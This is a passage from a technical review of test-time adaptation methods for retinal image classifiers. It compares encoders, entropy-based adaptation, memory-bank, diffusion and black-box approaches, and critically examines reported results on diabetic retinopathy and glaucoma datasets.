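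*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, covering ten public datasets. It trained a logistic-regression classifier on the features of each pretrained encoder, which was kept frozen. For any retinopathy, general vision encoders had a mean AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.690 for encoders pretrained on eye images. For referable retinopathy, the figures were 0.850 and 0.697.

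These averages make retinal pretraining look worse than it is. Two of the seven eye-specific encoders, both newer versions of RETFound, had an AUC of 0.50 on every dataset. This suggests a problem with how the classifier used their features, which Restrepo and colleagues did not rescale first. Leaving those two out raises the averages for the eye-specific encoders to about 0.77 and 0.78, still well below those of the general encoders. The remaining encoders also differ greatly. The next table gives mean AUCs for a selection, including some trained on image-text pairs.

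| Encoder | Pretraining | IDRiD | Messidor-2 | mBRSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | General images | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| CLIP | General images and text | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| RETFound, fundus version | Retinal images | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| VisionFM | Eye images | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| FLAIR | Retinal images and text | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
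| RET-CLIP | Retinal images and clinical reports | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The mBRSET photographs were taken with a mobile-phone camera, and the scores on them cover a glaucoma task as well as the two for retinopathy. VisionFM roughly matched DINOv2-L, while FLAIR and RET-CLIP outperformed both on IDRiD and Messidor-2. Training with text that describes the disease may teach an encoder more about lesions than training it to reconstruct missing patches, because most patches of a retina contain no disease. But EyeCLIP, another retinal image-and-text model, scored only 0.51 on IDRiD. Developers should therefore compare individual encoders instead of choosing one by its category.

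None of these scores estimates performance at an unseen site, because Restrepo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on images from the same dataset. The scores show whether the features are useful when graded local photographs are available. On the retinopathy tasks, the classifier's calibration error averaged 0.19 to 0.23 for the two groups of vision encoders. This error is hard to attribute to the encoders because Restrepo and colleagues gave diseased and healthy images equal total weight in training, which makes the predicted probabilities of disease too high wherever disease is uncommon.

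In FOCUS, Restrepo and colleagues tested how well language models that accept images transfer between datasets. They trained small add-on sets of parameters on one of two Brazilian datasets and tested the models on the other datasets. On these outside datasets, the training raised AUC by only 0.002 and accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and lowered calibration error by 0.018. It mostly changed how the models turned a score into a yes or a no, and hardly improved how they ranked patients.

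### When the encoder is sound and the classifier fails

A frozen encoder can work well at a new site while the classifier on top of it fails. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) used the fundus version of RETFound with several kinds of classifier. One of them, SNGP, is supposed to become less certain when an image is unlike its training data.

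| Classifier on frozen RETFound features | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, trained on APTOS | APTOS | 0.971 | 98.1% | 0.029 |
| SNGP, trained on APTOS | DDR | 0.583 | 27.0% | 0.217 |
| Ordinary softmax, trained on DDR | DDR | 0.869 | 77.7% | 0.022 |

The last row shows that RETFound's features contain useful information about disease in DDR photographs, but the classifier from APTOS could not use it. Its uncertainty estimates also flagged few of the eyes it missed. The classifier missed 616 referable eyes in the full DDR set, and it still missed 519 after Mardhani set aside the 20% of images with the most uncertain predictions for human review.

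Mardhani tested only the SNGP classifier across datasets, so a plain classifier might have done better. The Canon-to-Nikon study found a similar difference in performance between classifiers that used the same frozen features. The AUC of 0.869 on DDR is far above RETFound's scores on IDRiD and Messidor-2 in FOCUS. The datasets differ, but the number of graded images may be part of the reason, since Mardhani trained the DDR classifier on 8,765 and IDRiD has only 516 in total. At a hospital with few graded photographs, a retinal encoder may do much worse than published results suggest.

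### Standardising colour during pretraining

A retinal encoder may also keep traces of each camera's colours, because the reconstruction task does not train it to discard them. In *Revisiting Masked Image Modeling with Standardized Color Space*, Jang, Kang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training their network to reconstruct partly hidden photographs in a standard set of colours. A classifier then combines features from the original and recoloured photographs, so it can still use any diagnostic colour that the conversion removes. They report gains of up to nearly 4% across three datasets.

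The published peer reviews give reasons for caution. Most of the experiments used glaucoma datasets, although the paper presents diabetic retinopathy as its main problem. One reviewer pointed out that the comparison had no plain baseline, and that the new method started from RETFound while the methods it was compared with were trained only on the benchmark images. The gain could therefore come from RETFound rather than the colour conversion. The reviewer later recommended rejection because the reply did not address these concerns.

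The standard colours may also be a problem. Jang and colleagues calculated a separate colour target for each diagnosis, after finding that average colours differed between diagnoses. The finished model doesn't need a diagnosis to recolour a photograph. But if diseased and healthy eyes in the training data came disproportionately from different cameras, the separate targets would preserve a colour difference that the method was meant to remove.

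## Updating the model on unlabelled images from the new site

A trained model can keep learning from ungraded photographs at a new site. The smallest change replaces a few stored averages, and the largest retrains every layer. Larger changes can correct more kinds of shift, but they can also do more damage, because there are no labels to show when the model has got worse.

### Replacing the batch-normalisation statistics

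Batch normalisation rescales each internal signal with a mean and variance stored from the source images. The simplest adaptation computes both again from the new site's photographs. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the values of one signal over a batch of target images, then

$$\mu_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad \sigma_T^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu_T)^2,\qquad \hat h_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

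The learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ keep their source values, so this step involves no training.

Suppose a signal has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the source camera. A patch of retina with a value of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it normalises to 1 (taking $\gamma$ as 1 and $\beta$ as 0). A brighter camera adds 3 to every value, so the same patch now gives 9. With the source camera's statistics it normalises to 2.5, a level that later layers rarely received during training. The new camera has a mean of 7 and the same standard deviation, so using its statistics brings the patch back to 1. Normalising with the new statistics would also undo a change that stretched all the values, such as higher contrast. It can't restore detail lost to blur or change the grading rules the model learned.

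The new statistics also depend on who the patients are. In a simplified example, a signal is 5 in every eye with referable disease and 1 in every other eye. If 20% of source eyes have referable disease, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6. In a hospital clinic where 80% of eyes have it, the mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is still 1.6.

| Eye | Normalised with source statistics | Normalised with the clinic's statistics |
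|---|---|---|
| Referable disease | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| No referable disease | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The signal for disease falls by three-quarters between the two columns, even though the camera is the same. A site that suspects a change in prevalence should therefore be wary of this method, although it looks the safest.

Small batches cause a similar problem by chance, since one very diseased eye can move the mean of four photographs a long way. A common compromise is to move the stored mean only a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean. In the brighter-camera example, the stored mean would go from 4 to 4.3 after one batch and reach about 6.7 after 22. With 32 photographs in a batch, the model would have graded about 700 photographs before the mean was 90% corrected.

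Some retinal evidence for adapting these layers comes from segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image. *Breaking the Single-Stage Barrier* first adjusts each incoming photograph to align its batch-normalisation statistics, then trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On five fundus datasets, this improved Dice, a measure of overlap between predicted and true outlines, by an average of 1.23% over earlier methods. Segmentation depends on many local decisions about pixels, so the result may not carry over to models that give a single grade for the whole eye.

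### TENT and the entropy step

TENT, short for test entropy, trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during use. In a ResNet-50 with a five-grade head, those parameters number 53,120 out of about 23.5 million. *Tent* (2020) requires only a trained model that outputs probabilities and is differentiable, so that a gradient can pass back through it. The training signal is the entropy of the model's own predictions:

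$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one grade has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 1.61 when all five grades are equally likely. TENT lowers the average entropy of each batch. This can work because unfamiliar images often make a model less certain, and confident predictions are usually right more often than uncertain ones.

With a single yes-or-no output, the effect is easy to follow. Let $a$ be the logit, the score before conversion to a probability, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$ be the probability of referable disease. The gradient of the entropy is

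$$\frac{dH}{da}=-a\,p\,(1-p)$$

At a logit of 1 the probability is 0.73, and the gradient is $-1\times0.73\times0.27$, or about −0.197. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 1 the logit rises to 1.197 and the probability to 0.77. The true label doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Training with a label would give a different step for each kind of eye:

| Training signal | Change in logit if the eye is referable | Change in logit if it is not |
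|---|---|---|
| True label | +0.269 | −0.731 |
| Entropy | +0.197 | +0.197 |

TENT averages the gradient over a batch and changes parameters that every later photograph passes through, rather than directly adjusting the logit of one eye. The update may help even patients the model initially got wrong if most of the predictions in the batch are right, but it makes the model more confident in its errors if most are wrong.

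The entropy step also does not use the clinic's referral threshold. With a yes-or-no output, it pushes every probability away from 0.5. An eye with a probability of 0.45 would be referred at a threshold of 0.40, but the step would lower its probability towards zero.

The same thing can happen with five grades. The eye in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4. Because grade 0 is the most likely single grade, one entropy step of size 1 on the five scores lowers the probability of referable disease from 0.45 to 0.44. Further steps could take it below 0.40, and the clinic would then stop referring the patient. A screening service that tries TENT should therefore measure accuracy and also count the patients who cross its own threshold.

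### Choosing which images to learn from

Proxy tasks train a model on a side problem that needs no labels. Too much progress on a proxy task can interfere with the main one, but *Tent* argues that entropy minimisation needs no such limit. Later work gives reason to doubt this. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports EATA's finding that adapting to images with high entropy can hurt performance, and adds that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate.

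EATA therefore learns only from images whose entropy is below a preset threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the aim as avoiding both unreliable and redundant test data. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{i:\,H(x_i)<H_0}H(x_i)+\lambda\sum_{m}\omega_m\big(\theta_m-\theta_m^{0}\big)^2$$

The first sum leaves out uncertain images, and EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble those for images it has already used. The second sum penalises moving parameters away from their source values $\theta_m^0$, with a larger weight $\omega_m$ for parameters that mattered more on the source data. To estimate these weights, the developers have to process a small set of images like the source ones before they send the model to the hospital.

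A common choice for $H_0$ is 0.4 times the maximum entropy. For a yes-or-no model, this keeps only eyes with a probability above about 0.92 or below about 0.08, so the eye with a probability of 0.73 would no longer affect training.

In a screening clinic, this filter can skew the training images towards healthy eyes. Suppose a batch has 24 healthy eyes and eight diseased ones, and the model is confident about 18 of the healthy eyes and two of the diseased. Healthy eyes then make up 90% of the training images, compared with 75% of the batch.

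SAR uses the same kind of entropy filter and adds a search for flat regions, much as SWAD does during source training. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;H(x;\theta+\varepsilon)$$

For each batch, SAR first finds the small parameter change $\varepsilon$ that raises entropy most. It then calculates the gradient at the changed parameters and applies it to the original ones. This favours parameter values where a small disturbance has little effect, so a few misleading images should do less damage. Each update needs two backward passes, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. SAR can also update the scale and shift in layer normalisation, so it works with vision transformers.

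Neither method protects against confident mistakes. Mardhani's uncertainty estimates flagged few of the referable eyes that his classifier missed on DDR. His uncertainty score differs from EATA's entropy filter, but a filter with the same weakness would let the model train on images of many of those missed eyes and learn to call similar eyes healthy.

### Asking neighbouring images for a label

AdaContrast tries to catch some confident mistakes by comparing each photograph with similar ones. It keeps a queue of features and predictions from recent target images. For a new photograph $x$, it finds the $n$ stored images with the closest features, $\mathcal N(x)$, and averages their predictions:

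$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(x)}p_k(x_j)$$

AdaContrast averages the neighbours' probabilities for each grade and uses the grade with the highest average as the pseudo-label. Suppose a model gives an eye a 0.45 probability of referable disease, while its four nearest neighbours have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The neighbours' average is 0.75, so AdaContrast labels the eye referable, whereas the entropy step would have pushed the eye's probability below 0.45.

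AdaContrast takes this pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of the photograph and trains the network to predict it from a heavily altered one. It also uses a contrastive loss like GDRNet's, but doesn't push apart photographs with the same pseudo-label. These losses update the whole network, so it can learn new features instead of only rescaling old ones, but it can also much more easily lose what it learned from the source labels.

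A photograph's nearest neighbours help only if the model's features group photographs by disease. If the features group them by camera instead, the neighbours may all come from the same camera, which could make their shared prediction wrong. A service with several cameras can check a sample of neighbours to see whether they have the same disease grade or were only taken with the same camera.

### How FunOTTA works

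*FunOTTA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of neighbours to fundus photographs without changing the backbone. As described in the November 2025 revision, the method combines a memory bank with class-conditional estimates and a training objective that rewards consistent predictions. The classifier adapts gradually as photographs arrive. The method is also designed to reduce harmful bias from prior knowledge. The revision reports better results than several other adaptation methods for two diseases and with different backbones.

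The first version, *Graph-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Glaucoma Diagnosis using Fundus Photography* (2024), sets out the equations and tests them on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. It has the same main parts as the revision, and they work in four steps:

1. The frozen backbone converts a photograph into a feature vector, and the classifier predicts a class. The memory bank stores the vector, scaled to length one, under that class. Before the first patient arrives, the bank contains only the source classifier's own weight vector for each class.
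2. The method finds the eight stored vectors closest to the new photograph. These may come from either class.
3. Several small linear modules transform the stored vectors and calculate the average, or centroid, of each class. Each of the eight neighbours then votes for the class with the nearest centroid. If six vote for glaucoma and two against, the photograph's estimated probability of glaucoma is 0.75.
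4. Training adjusts the linear modules and the classifier so that their predictions match the vote and each other.

If $\hat p$ is the neighbours' vote, $p^{\text{proto}}$ is the prediction from the centroids and $g$ is the classifier's prediction, the objective is

$$L=D_{EP}\big(p^{\text{proto}}\,\Vert\,\hat p\big)+\lambda_1D_{EP}\big(g\,\Vert\,\hat p\big)+\lambda_2D_{KL}\big(g\,\Vert\,p^{\text{proto}}\big)$$

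$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D_{EP}$ is the same divergence with a larger weight for photographs whose predictions have high entropy, whereas EATA discards those photographs. Zeng and colleagues can use them because the target is the neighbours' vote, not the photograph's own uncertain prediction. However, a high-entropy photograph with misleading neighbours will have an unusually large influence.

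The paper describes the stored images as reliable, but its published update rule adds every photograph to the bank, whatever the model's confidence, and sets no limit on the bank's size. In a screening service where the model flags 10% of eyes, the bank would hold about 900 unflagged eyes and 100 flagged ones after 1,000 photographs. The eight nearest neighbours would then often come from the unflagged group simply because it covers the feature space more densely.

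Other methods select more actively which images to keep in memory. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes memories that balance the classes or spread their contents over time, and a score that combines an image's age with the uncertainty of its prediction. Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026), in *GoTTA be Diverse*, compared these policies separately from the adaptation method. Storing varied images within each class helped most when the memory was small and the images did not arrive in random order. They tested artificially corrupted images and video, not retinal images, but clinics don't see patients in random order either. Without a policy that favours variety, a Monday diabetes clinic for older people could fill the memory with near-identical cases before a younger group arrived on Tuesday.

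### The glaucoma results

Zeng and colleagues trained the first version on two source datasets and adapted it to seven target datasets, two of which combined smaller collections. An extra training module that learned relations between regions of the retina had already improved the frozen model in the table. The figures are averages over the seven targets.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | AUC, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | AUC, ViT-B/16 |
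|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 64.9% | 0.669 | 63.3% | 0.607 |
| Entropy minimisation, classifier only | 65.2% | 0.673 | 63.1% | 0.606 |
| Confident pseudo-labels, classifier only | 66.5% | 0.678 | 63.3% | 0.601 |
| T3A, which rebuilds the classifier without training | 70.1% | 0.699 | 64.5% | 0.617 |
| TAST, which trains an added module on neighbours' labels | 72.1% | 0.708 | 65.7% | 0.624 |
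| Zeng and colleagues' adaptation | 73.9% | 0.720 | 66.8% | 0.645 |

With the third backbone, gMLP-S, the method raised accuracy from 67.1% to 72.8% and AUC from 0.643 to 0.700. It therefore improved three quite different networks, though the gain was much smaller for the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, than for ResNet-18.

The entropy result is weak evidence against TENT because Zeng and colleagues applied entropy minimisation to the linear classifier, whereas TENT updates the batch-normalisation parameters. If a new camera's brightness had distorted the backbone's features, their version could not have corrected them.

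Even the gain of 0.3 percentage points from entropy minimisation with ResNet-18 may not be real. On the DRISHTI target, the frozen model's accuracy of 74.26% corresponds to 75 correct out of 101 images. The adapted model's accuracy is exactly 75.00%, which fits 72 out of 96, or three full batches of 32. The figures for the other targets fit the same pattern, so the adapted models seem to have skipped the last incomplete batch. Leaving out those images could produce the whole 0.3-point gain without changing any predictions, but it can't explain a gain of nine points.

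The larger gains should be compared with a classifier that assigns every image in a target dataset to that dataset's larger class, which would have a mean accuracy of about 70%. The frozen ResNet-18 was below that level, and the adapted model was only about four points above it. On the ORIGA dataset, adaptation raised accuracy from 37.7% to 56.7%, but always choosing the larger class would have scored 74.2%. Adaptation also raised the mean AUC to 0.720, which means the model ranked patients better, though this is still modest for a diagnostic test.

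### When the source dataset reveals the diagnosis

The source data may explain why the frozen model performed so badly. All 3,269 EyePACS images belonged to one class, and 4,151 of the 4,442 OIA-ODIR images belonged to the other. A network could therefore have classified 96% of the source images correctly by recognising which dataset each came from, without using any information from the optic nerve.

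The EyePACS images were probably the ones with glaucoma, although the paper's table shows the opposite. The table's glaucoma row adds up to 6,105 images, but the entire collection has only 4,817 with glaucoma, so the two row labels appear to be swapped. A model could use the shortcut whichever labelling is correct.

At a new site, a network that relied on this shortcut would tend to assign most photographs to the class whose source camera more closely resembled the site's own. The ORIGA result is consistent with that. The frozen model made 405 errors, at least 237 of which must have been among the 482 images in the larger class, even if it misclassified every image in the smaller one. Moving the boundary between the classes could therefore raise accuracy sharply without making the model better at detecting signs of glaucoma.

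The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zeng and colleagues draw. It shows that their adaptation partly repaired a classifier whose training data linked diagnosis with dataset, and did so better than the other methods they tried. It is unclear how much the adaptation would help a model trained on datasets that each contain both healthy and diseased eyes. The gain could well be smaller, because such a model would have less to repair.

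The class counts for each source dataset should be checked first in the 2025 revision too. Adding a second disease broadens the test, but it doesn't remove the shortcut if each dataset still contains mostly one class. Good results from sources with mixed classes would be much stronger evidence for FunOTTA, particularly if AUC improved within each target dataset.

### Settings that decide how much the model changes

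The choice of which parameters to update should depend on why performance dropped. Updating the normalisation layers is a sensible first step when a camera has changed the colour or contrast of the images. Updating the classifier makes more sense when the backbone's features still separate healthy and diseased eyes, as RETFound's did on DDR. None of these methods can adapt a model to a new grading protocol, because that requires local labels.

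Some systems update the encoder and the classifier in turn. RetExpert, the model in *A test-time clinically adaptive framework for detecting multiple fundus diseases*, first freezes its classifier and adapts the normalisation layers and some small added modules. It then freezes the encoder and trains the classifier on pseudo-labels weighted by its uncertainty estimates. Each stage is limited to one training step to keep the delay for the clinic short.

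Batch size affects the batch statistics, the gradient and the time needed to collect a batch. Zeng and colleagues used batches of 32 photographs, which would come from only four patients at a site that takes four views of each eye. A batch should include as many patients as possible, but a clinic that gives results on the spot can't wait for 32 people. It can grade each patient with the current model and save the photographs for a later update.

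The learning rate and batch size have to be chosen together. A service that takes 20,000 photographs a year makes 625 updates with batches of 32, but 5,000 with batches of four. At the same learning rate, the smaller batches allow the parameters to move up to eight times as far. Zeng and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for their linear modules, but that rate may not suit another model or other layers.

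Developers can choose the learning rate by treating one labelled source dataset as a stand-in for the new site. They train on the other datasets, adapt the model to this one without its labels, and use the labels only to compare settings. They then keep the chosen settings fixed at the hospital. If they tune the settings on the hospital's own labels, the fair comparison is with a model that uses the same labels to set its threshold or retrain its classifier.

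Online adaptation updates the model as patients arrive. This lets it respond to a new lamp or camera, but the same photograph may get one grade on Monday and another on Friday. To explain an old decision, the hospital would need to keep each version of the parameters or enough information to reconstruct it.

Offline adaptation updates the model on a stored collection of images and then keeps it fixed, so staff can test that exact version before it grades any patient's images. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* recommends using an independent set of target patients to compare the locked source model, an adaptation procedure specified in advance and a model trained with target labels. For most hospitals with a new permanent camera, offline adaptation seems the better first choice, because the shift is stable and the model has little need for further updates.

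An online model also needs a rule for when to return to its source parameters. *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt* (2024), a study of medical image segmentation, lists resetting as one existing response to accumulated errors and forgotten source knowledge. Continuous updating keeps useful learning but also keeps mistakes. Resetting after every batch limits the damage from any one group of patients, but it discards useful learning too.

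A site with two cameras can adapt a separate copy of the source model for each. Otherwise, a morning of Canon photographs would change the model that grades the afternoon's Nikon photographs, and neither camera would have a stable version. If one camera takes only a few photographs a week, it may be better to leave its copy frozen until there are enough to adapt and test it properly.

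## Adapting the image or the prediction while the model stays fixed

A clinic can also leave the model's parameters fixed and change only the input photograph or the output probabilities. Updating the parameters can be difficult because patients often arrive one at a time, sometimes at different cameras, so there may be no batch of similar images to learn from. A model that learns from every photograph can let one patient's blurred image alter the next patient's grade. If the parameters never change, a hospital can also easily check that it is still running the version it approved.

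Even when the network is frozen, a result can still depend on earlier patients, because some methods keep a memory of them outside the network or train an image filter as patients arrive. Changing the photograph also risks removing a lesion, or creating one, before the model grades the eye.

### Colour and contrast correction

The simplest correction gives each photograph the average colour and contrast of the source images. For each colour channel, it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the retina and replaces them with the source values:

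$$x'=\sigma_S\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_S$$

This correction removes a yellow cast or the effect of a dim lamp, and it works on a single image. However, lesions also affect $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose healthy retina has a green value of 100 and haemorrhages have a value of 40, with no other variation. If haemorrhages cover 5% of the retina, they are 4.6 standard deviations darker than their surroundings. If they cover 25%, the standard deviation doubles and they are 2.3 standard deviations darker, so the correction makes them fainter in the eye with more bleeding. A clinic can avoid this by calculating one fixed correction for each camera from earlier photographs.

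Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) instead divides the photograph into small tiles, spreads the brightness values in each tile more evenly, and caps the increase in contrast with a clip limit. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, an 8 by 8 grid of tiles and a clip limit of 2.0. Each tile is then 28 pixels wide, and contrast within it can roughly double. The added contrast makes a faint red dot easier to detect, but it also amplifies camera noise, which can look like a microaneurysm.

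The researchers applied the same CLAHE settings to every network they compared, so their results don't show whether CLAHE helps at a new site. The earlier experiments by Boumeshed and colleagues and by Abinash and Krishnamoorthy don't answer that question either, and none of these groups checked whether the correction added lesions to the images or removed them.

### Redrawing the photograph by diffusion

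A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Diffusion Models for Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Fundus Image Classification*, use one to redraw each new photograph in the style of the source images before a frozen ResNet-50 grades it. Their method, DiffCTA, first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph $x_0$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

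As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls and less of the photograph remains. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, a red dot that was 0.1 darker than its surroundings is 0.05 darker, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The diffusion model then removes the noise over 50 steps and fills in missing detail from what it learned on source photographs. It may replace the dot with smooth retina if most of those photographs showed healthy eyes, or it could add lesions that the patient doesn't have if many showed disease.

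At each step, DiffCTA estimates the finished image and adjusts it in three ways:

- Content guidance reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original photograph.
- Style guidance uses BioMedCLIP, a model that compares medical images with text, to match the image to the word "fundus".
- Consistency guidance lowers the entropy of the classifier's average prediction over several augmented copies.

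Content guidance should preserve the disc and large vessels, but it weights every pixel equally, so a four-pixel dot counts for only 0.006% of the diffusion model's 256 by 256 pixel image. Style guidance does not move the image towards the source camera's style, since photographs from any camera match the word "fundus". The published update also subtracts the gradient of this match, which would worsen the match, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the method. Consistency guidance rewards confident predictions, as TENT does, so it could favour removing a faint haemorrhage that had made the classifier uncertain.

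Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of four retinopathy datasets and tested it on the other three. Mean accuracy rose from 52.0% with the frozen model to 55.6% with DiffCTA. An earlier diffusion method, DDA, reached 54.7%, so DiffCTA's new guidance added less than one percentage point. Three-quarters of DiffCTA's gain came from one of the four results, which rose from 46.7% to 57.3%. The others rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The large gain seems to belong to the model trained on Messidor-2. The table labels its columns as target domains, but the ablation figures suggest that they are the training datasets. TENT, EATA and SAR all scored below the frozen model, but they had to adapt to one image at a time.

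No experiment tested whether lesions survived the redrawing. A reviewer asked what the method preserves and why there was no measure of image quality, and Liu and colleagues replied that the guidance preserves structures such as the optic disc. They also gave accuracy for each grade, including 35.0% for proliferative disease with DiffCTA and 30.4% with DDA. They didn't give the same figures for the frozen model, so the results can't show whether redrawing made any grade harder to recognise. The figures are also difficult to reconcile with the main result of 55.6%, because DiffCTA's five accuracies would give about 66% overall on a dataset with APTOS's mix of grades.

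Lesion outlines, such as those in IDRiD, would allow a direct test. Graders could mark the lesions in redrawn photographs without seeing the originals, and comparing their marks with the outlines would show how many lesions had disappeared and how many new ones had appeared. The test should include healthy eyes, where any new lesion is false. A clinic would also need to use the same random noise on every run, or the same photograph could get a different grade the second time. The method is slow but usable, taking about 7 seconds and 8.8 gigabytes of memory, and human graders can still work from the original photograph.

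### When the model is only available as a service

Some hospitals send photographs to a company's server and receive only a grade. DiffCTA can't work there, because consistency guidance needs gradients from the classifier. Su and colleagues designed GUES for this situation. It trains a small variational autoencoder to produce a change $\delta$ for each photograph, and the company's model then grades $\hat x=x+\delta$.

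The training target is a saliency map, which highlights pixels that stand out from their surroundings. Su and colleagues define it as

$$g(h,w)=\sum_{r\in\{1,3,7\}}\max\{I(h,w)-\bar I_r(h,w),\,0\}$$

where $I(h,w)$ is the brightness of a pixel and $\bar I_r$ is the average brightness of its neighbours up to $r$ pixels away. This formula gives a positive score only to pixels brighter than their surroundings. An exudate pixel that is 60 units brighter than uniform retina scores 180 over the three distances. A red dot that is 60 units darker scores 0, and the pixels next to it score about 9. If the code follows the formula, the map highlights exudates but gives almost no signal for microaneurysms, the only sign of grade 1.

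Training makes the altered photograph more like this map, but a complete match would be harmful. In an ablation that used the maps as input instead of the photographs, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 53.9% for the frozen model on ordinary photographs. GUES therefore has to change the photograph only partially, and that change may have little to do with lesions. The autoencoder's latent space, its internal summary of the image, has a dimension of 10. If that means ten numbers per photograph, it can describe a broad colour change but not the positions of dozens of lesions. The paper's plots show large changes in overall colour. Su and colleagues didn't compare GUES with ordinary colour matching, which is much simpler and might have worked as well.

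They tested it on 12 transfers between four datasets. Each row below averages the three transfers from one source.

| Source dataset | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, GUES | QWK, frozen | QWK, GUES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| DDR | 53.3% | 63.8% | 0.560 | 0.660 |
| DeepDRiD | 49.5% | 50.7% | 0.629 | 0.639 |
| Messidor-2 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 0.617 | 0.630 |

Over all 12 transfers, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 58.4% and QWK from 0.601 to 0.629. But QWK fell in five transfers, and about 90% of its total gain came from the three transfers that used models trained on DDR. In the other nine, QWK rose by an average of only 0.004. Su and colleagues support their claim about lesions with heatmaps of an example photograph, but didn't measure whether the altered images still showed each lesion.

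GUES leaves the company's model unchanged, but its image filter learns from batches of incoming photographs. A hospital that wants stable results would have to train the filter offline on stored photographs from the new site, then freeze it.

### Class templates

T3A changes the last step of the classifier without any gradient training. A linear classifier compares an eye's feature vector $z$ with one weight vector per grade, which acts as a template for that grade. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, replace each template with the average of the original and the features of new images that the classifier assigned to that grade:

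$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{z\in S_k}\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert},\qquad a_k=z\cdot c_k$$

The set $S_k$ starts with the source template and grows as photographs arrive. To limit errors, T3A keeps only the examples with the lowest entropy.

For instance, suppose the healthy template is $(1,0)$ and the referable one is $(0,1)$. At a new site, the classifier labels an eye with features $(0.6,0.8)$ as referable, so T3A moves the referable template to $(0.3,0.9)$. The next eye has features $(0.75,0.66)$. The old templates would have given it scores of 0.75 for healthy and 0.66 for referable, but the new referable score is 0.82, so its label changes from healthy to referable. This corrects an error if the second eye is diseased, but if both eyes are healthy, the first misclassification has caused a second.

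T3A keeps the backbone fixed, but its templates depend on every earlier patient. Iwasawa and Matsuo warn that it is hard to thoroughly test a model in advance if it can change at any time, and they suggest offline updates for sensitive uses. On four benchmarks of everyday images, T3A raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%.

T3A's gains varied widely across Zeng and colleagues' glaucoma datasets. With ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points on BEH and 13.6 on ORIGA, but the changes on the other five targets ranged from −0.2 to 4.0 points. The frozen model was least accurate on BEH and ORIGA, so T3A may mostly have corrected errors caused by the source-data shortcut described earlier. With a vision transformer, accuracy on BEH fell slightly.

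### Averaging over augmented copies

Another way to change the prediction is to grade several augmented copies of a photograph and average the probabilities:

$$\bar p_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_k(T_i(x))$$

Here $T_i$ is the alteration that produces copy $i$. Averaging cancels some of the model's errors if they differ from copy to copy, but averaging more copies won't help if the model handles altered images badly in general.

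In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested test-time augmentation (TTA) on images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image lowered accuracy for 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The worst case was a ResNet-18 on bowel tissue, which fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The only improvement was from 74.2% to 75.8% on skin lesions. Most of the loss appeared with a single altered copy, and adding more recovered only part of it, which suggests that the errors on altered images are consistent rather than random.

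Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, because its stored statistics came from unaltered training images. But that can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression doesn't use batch normalisation and still lost 5.3 points on bowel tissue and 7.7 on blood cells. Resolution probably matters too, since the images were only 28 by 28 pixels and a 15-degree rotation changes many of their pixels. Changes of brightness, contrast and blur did less harm than flips, rotations and crops. Including the original image also reduced the harm, but less so with ten or more copies.

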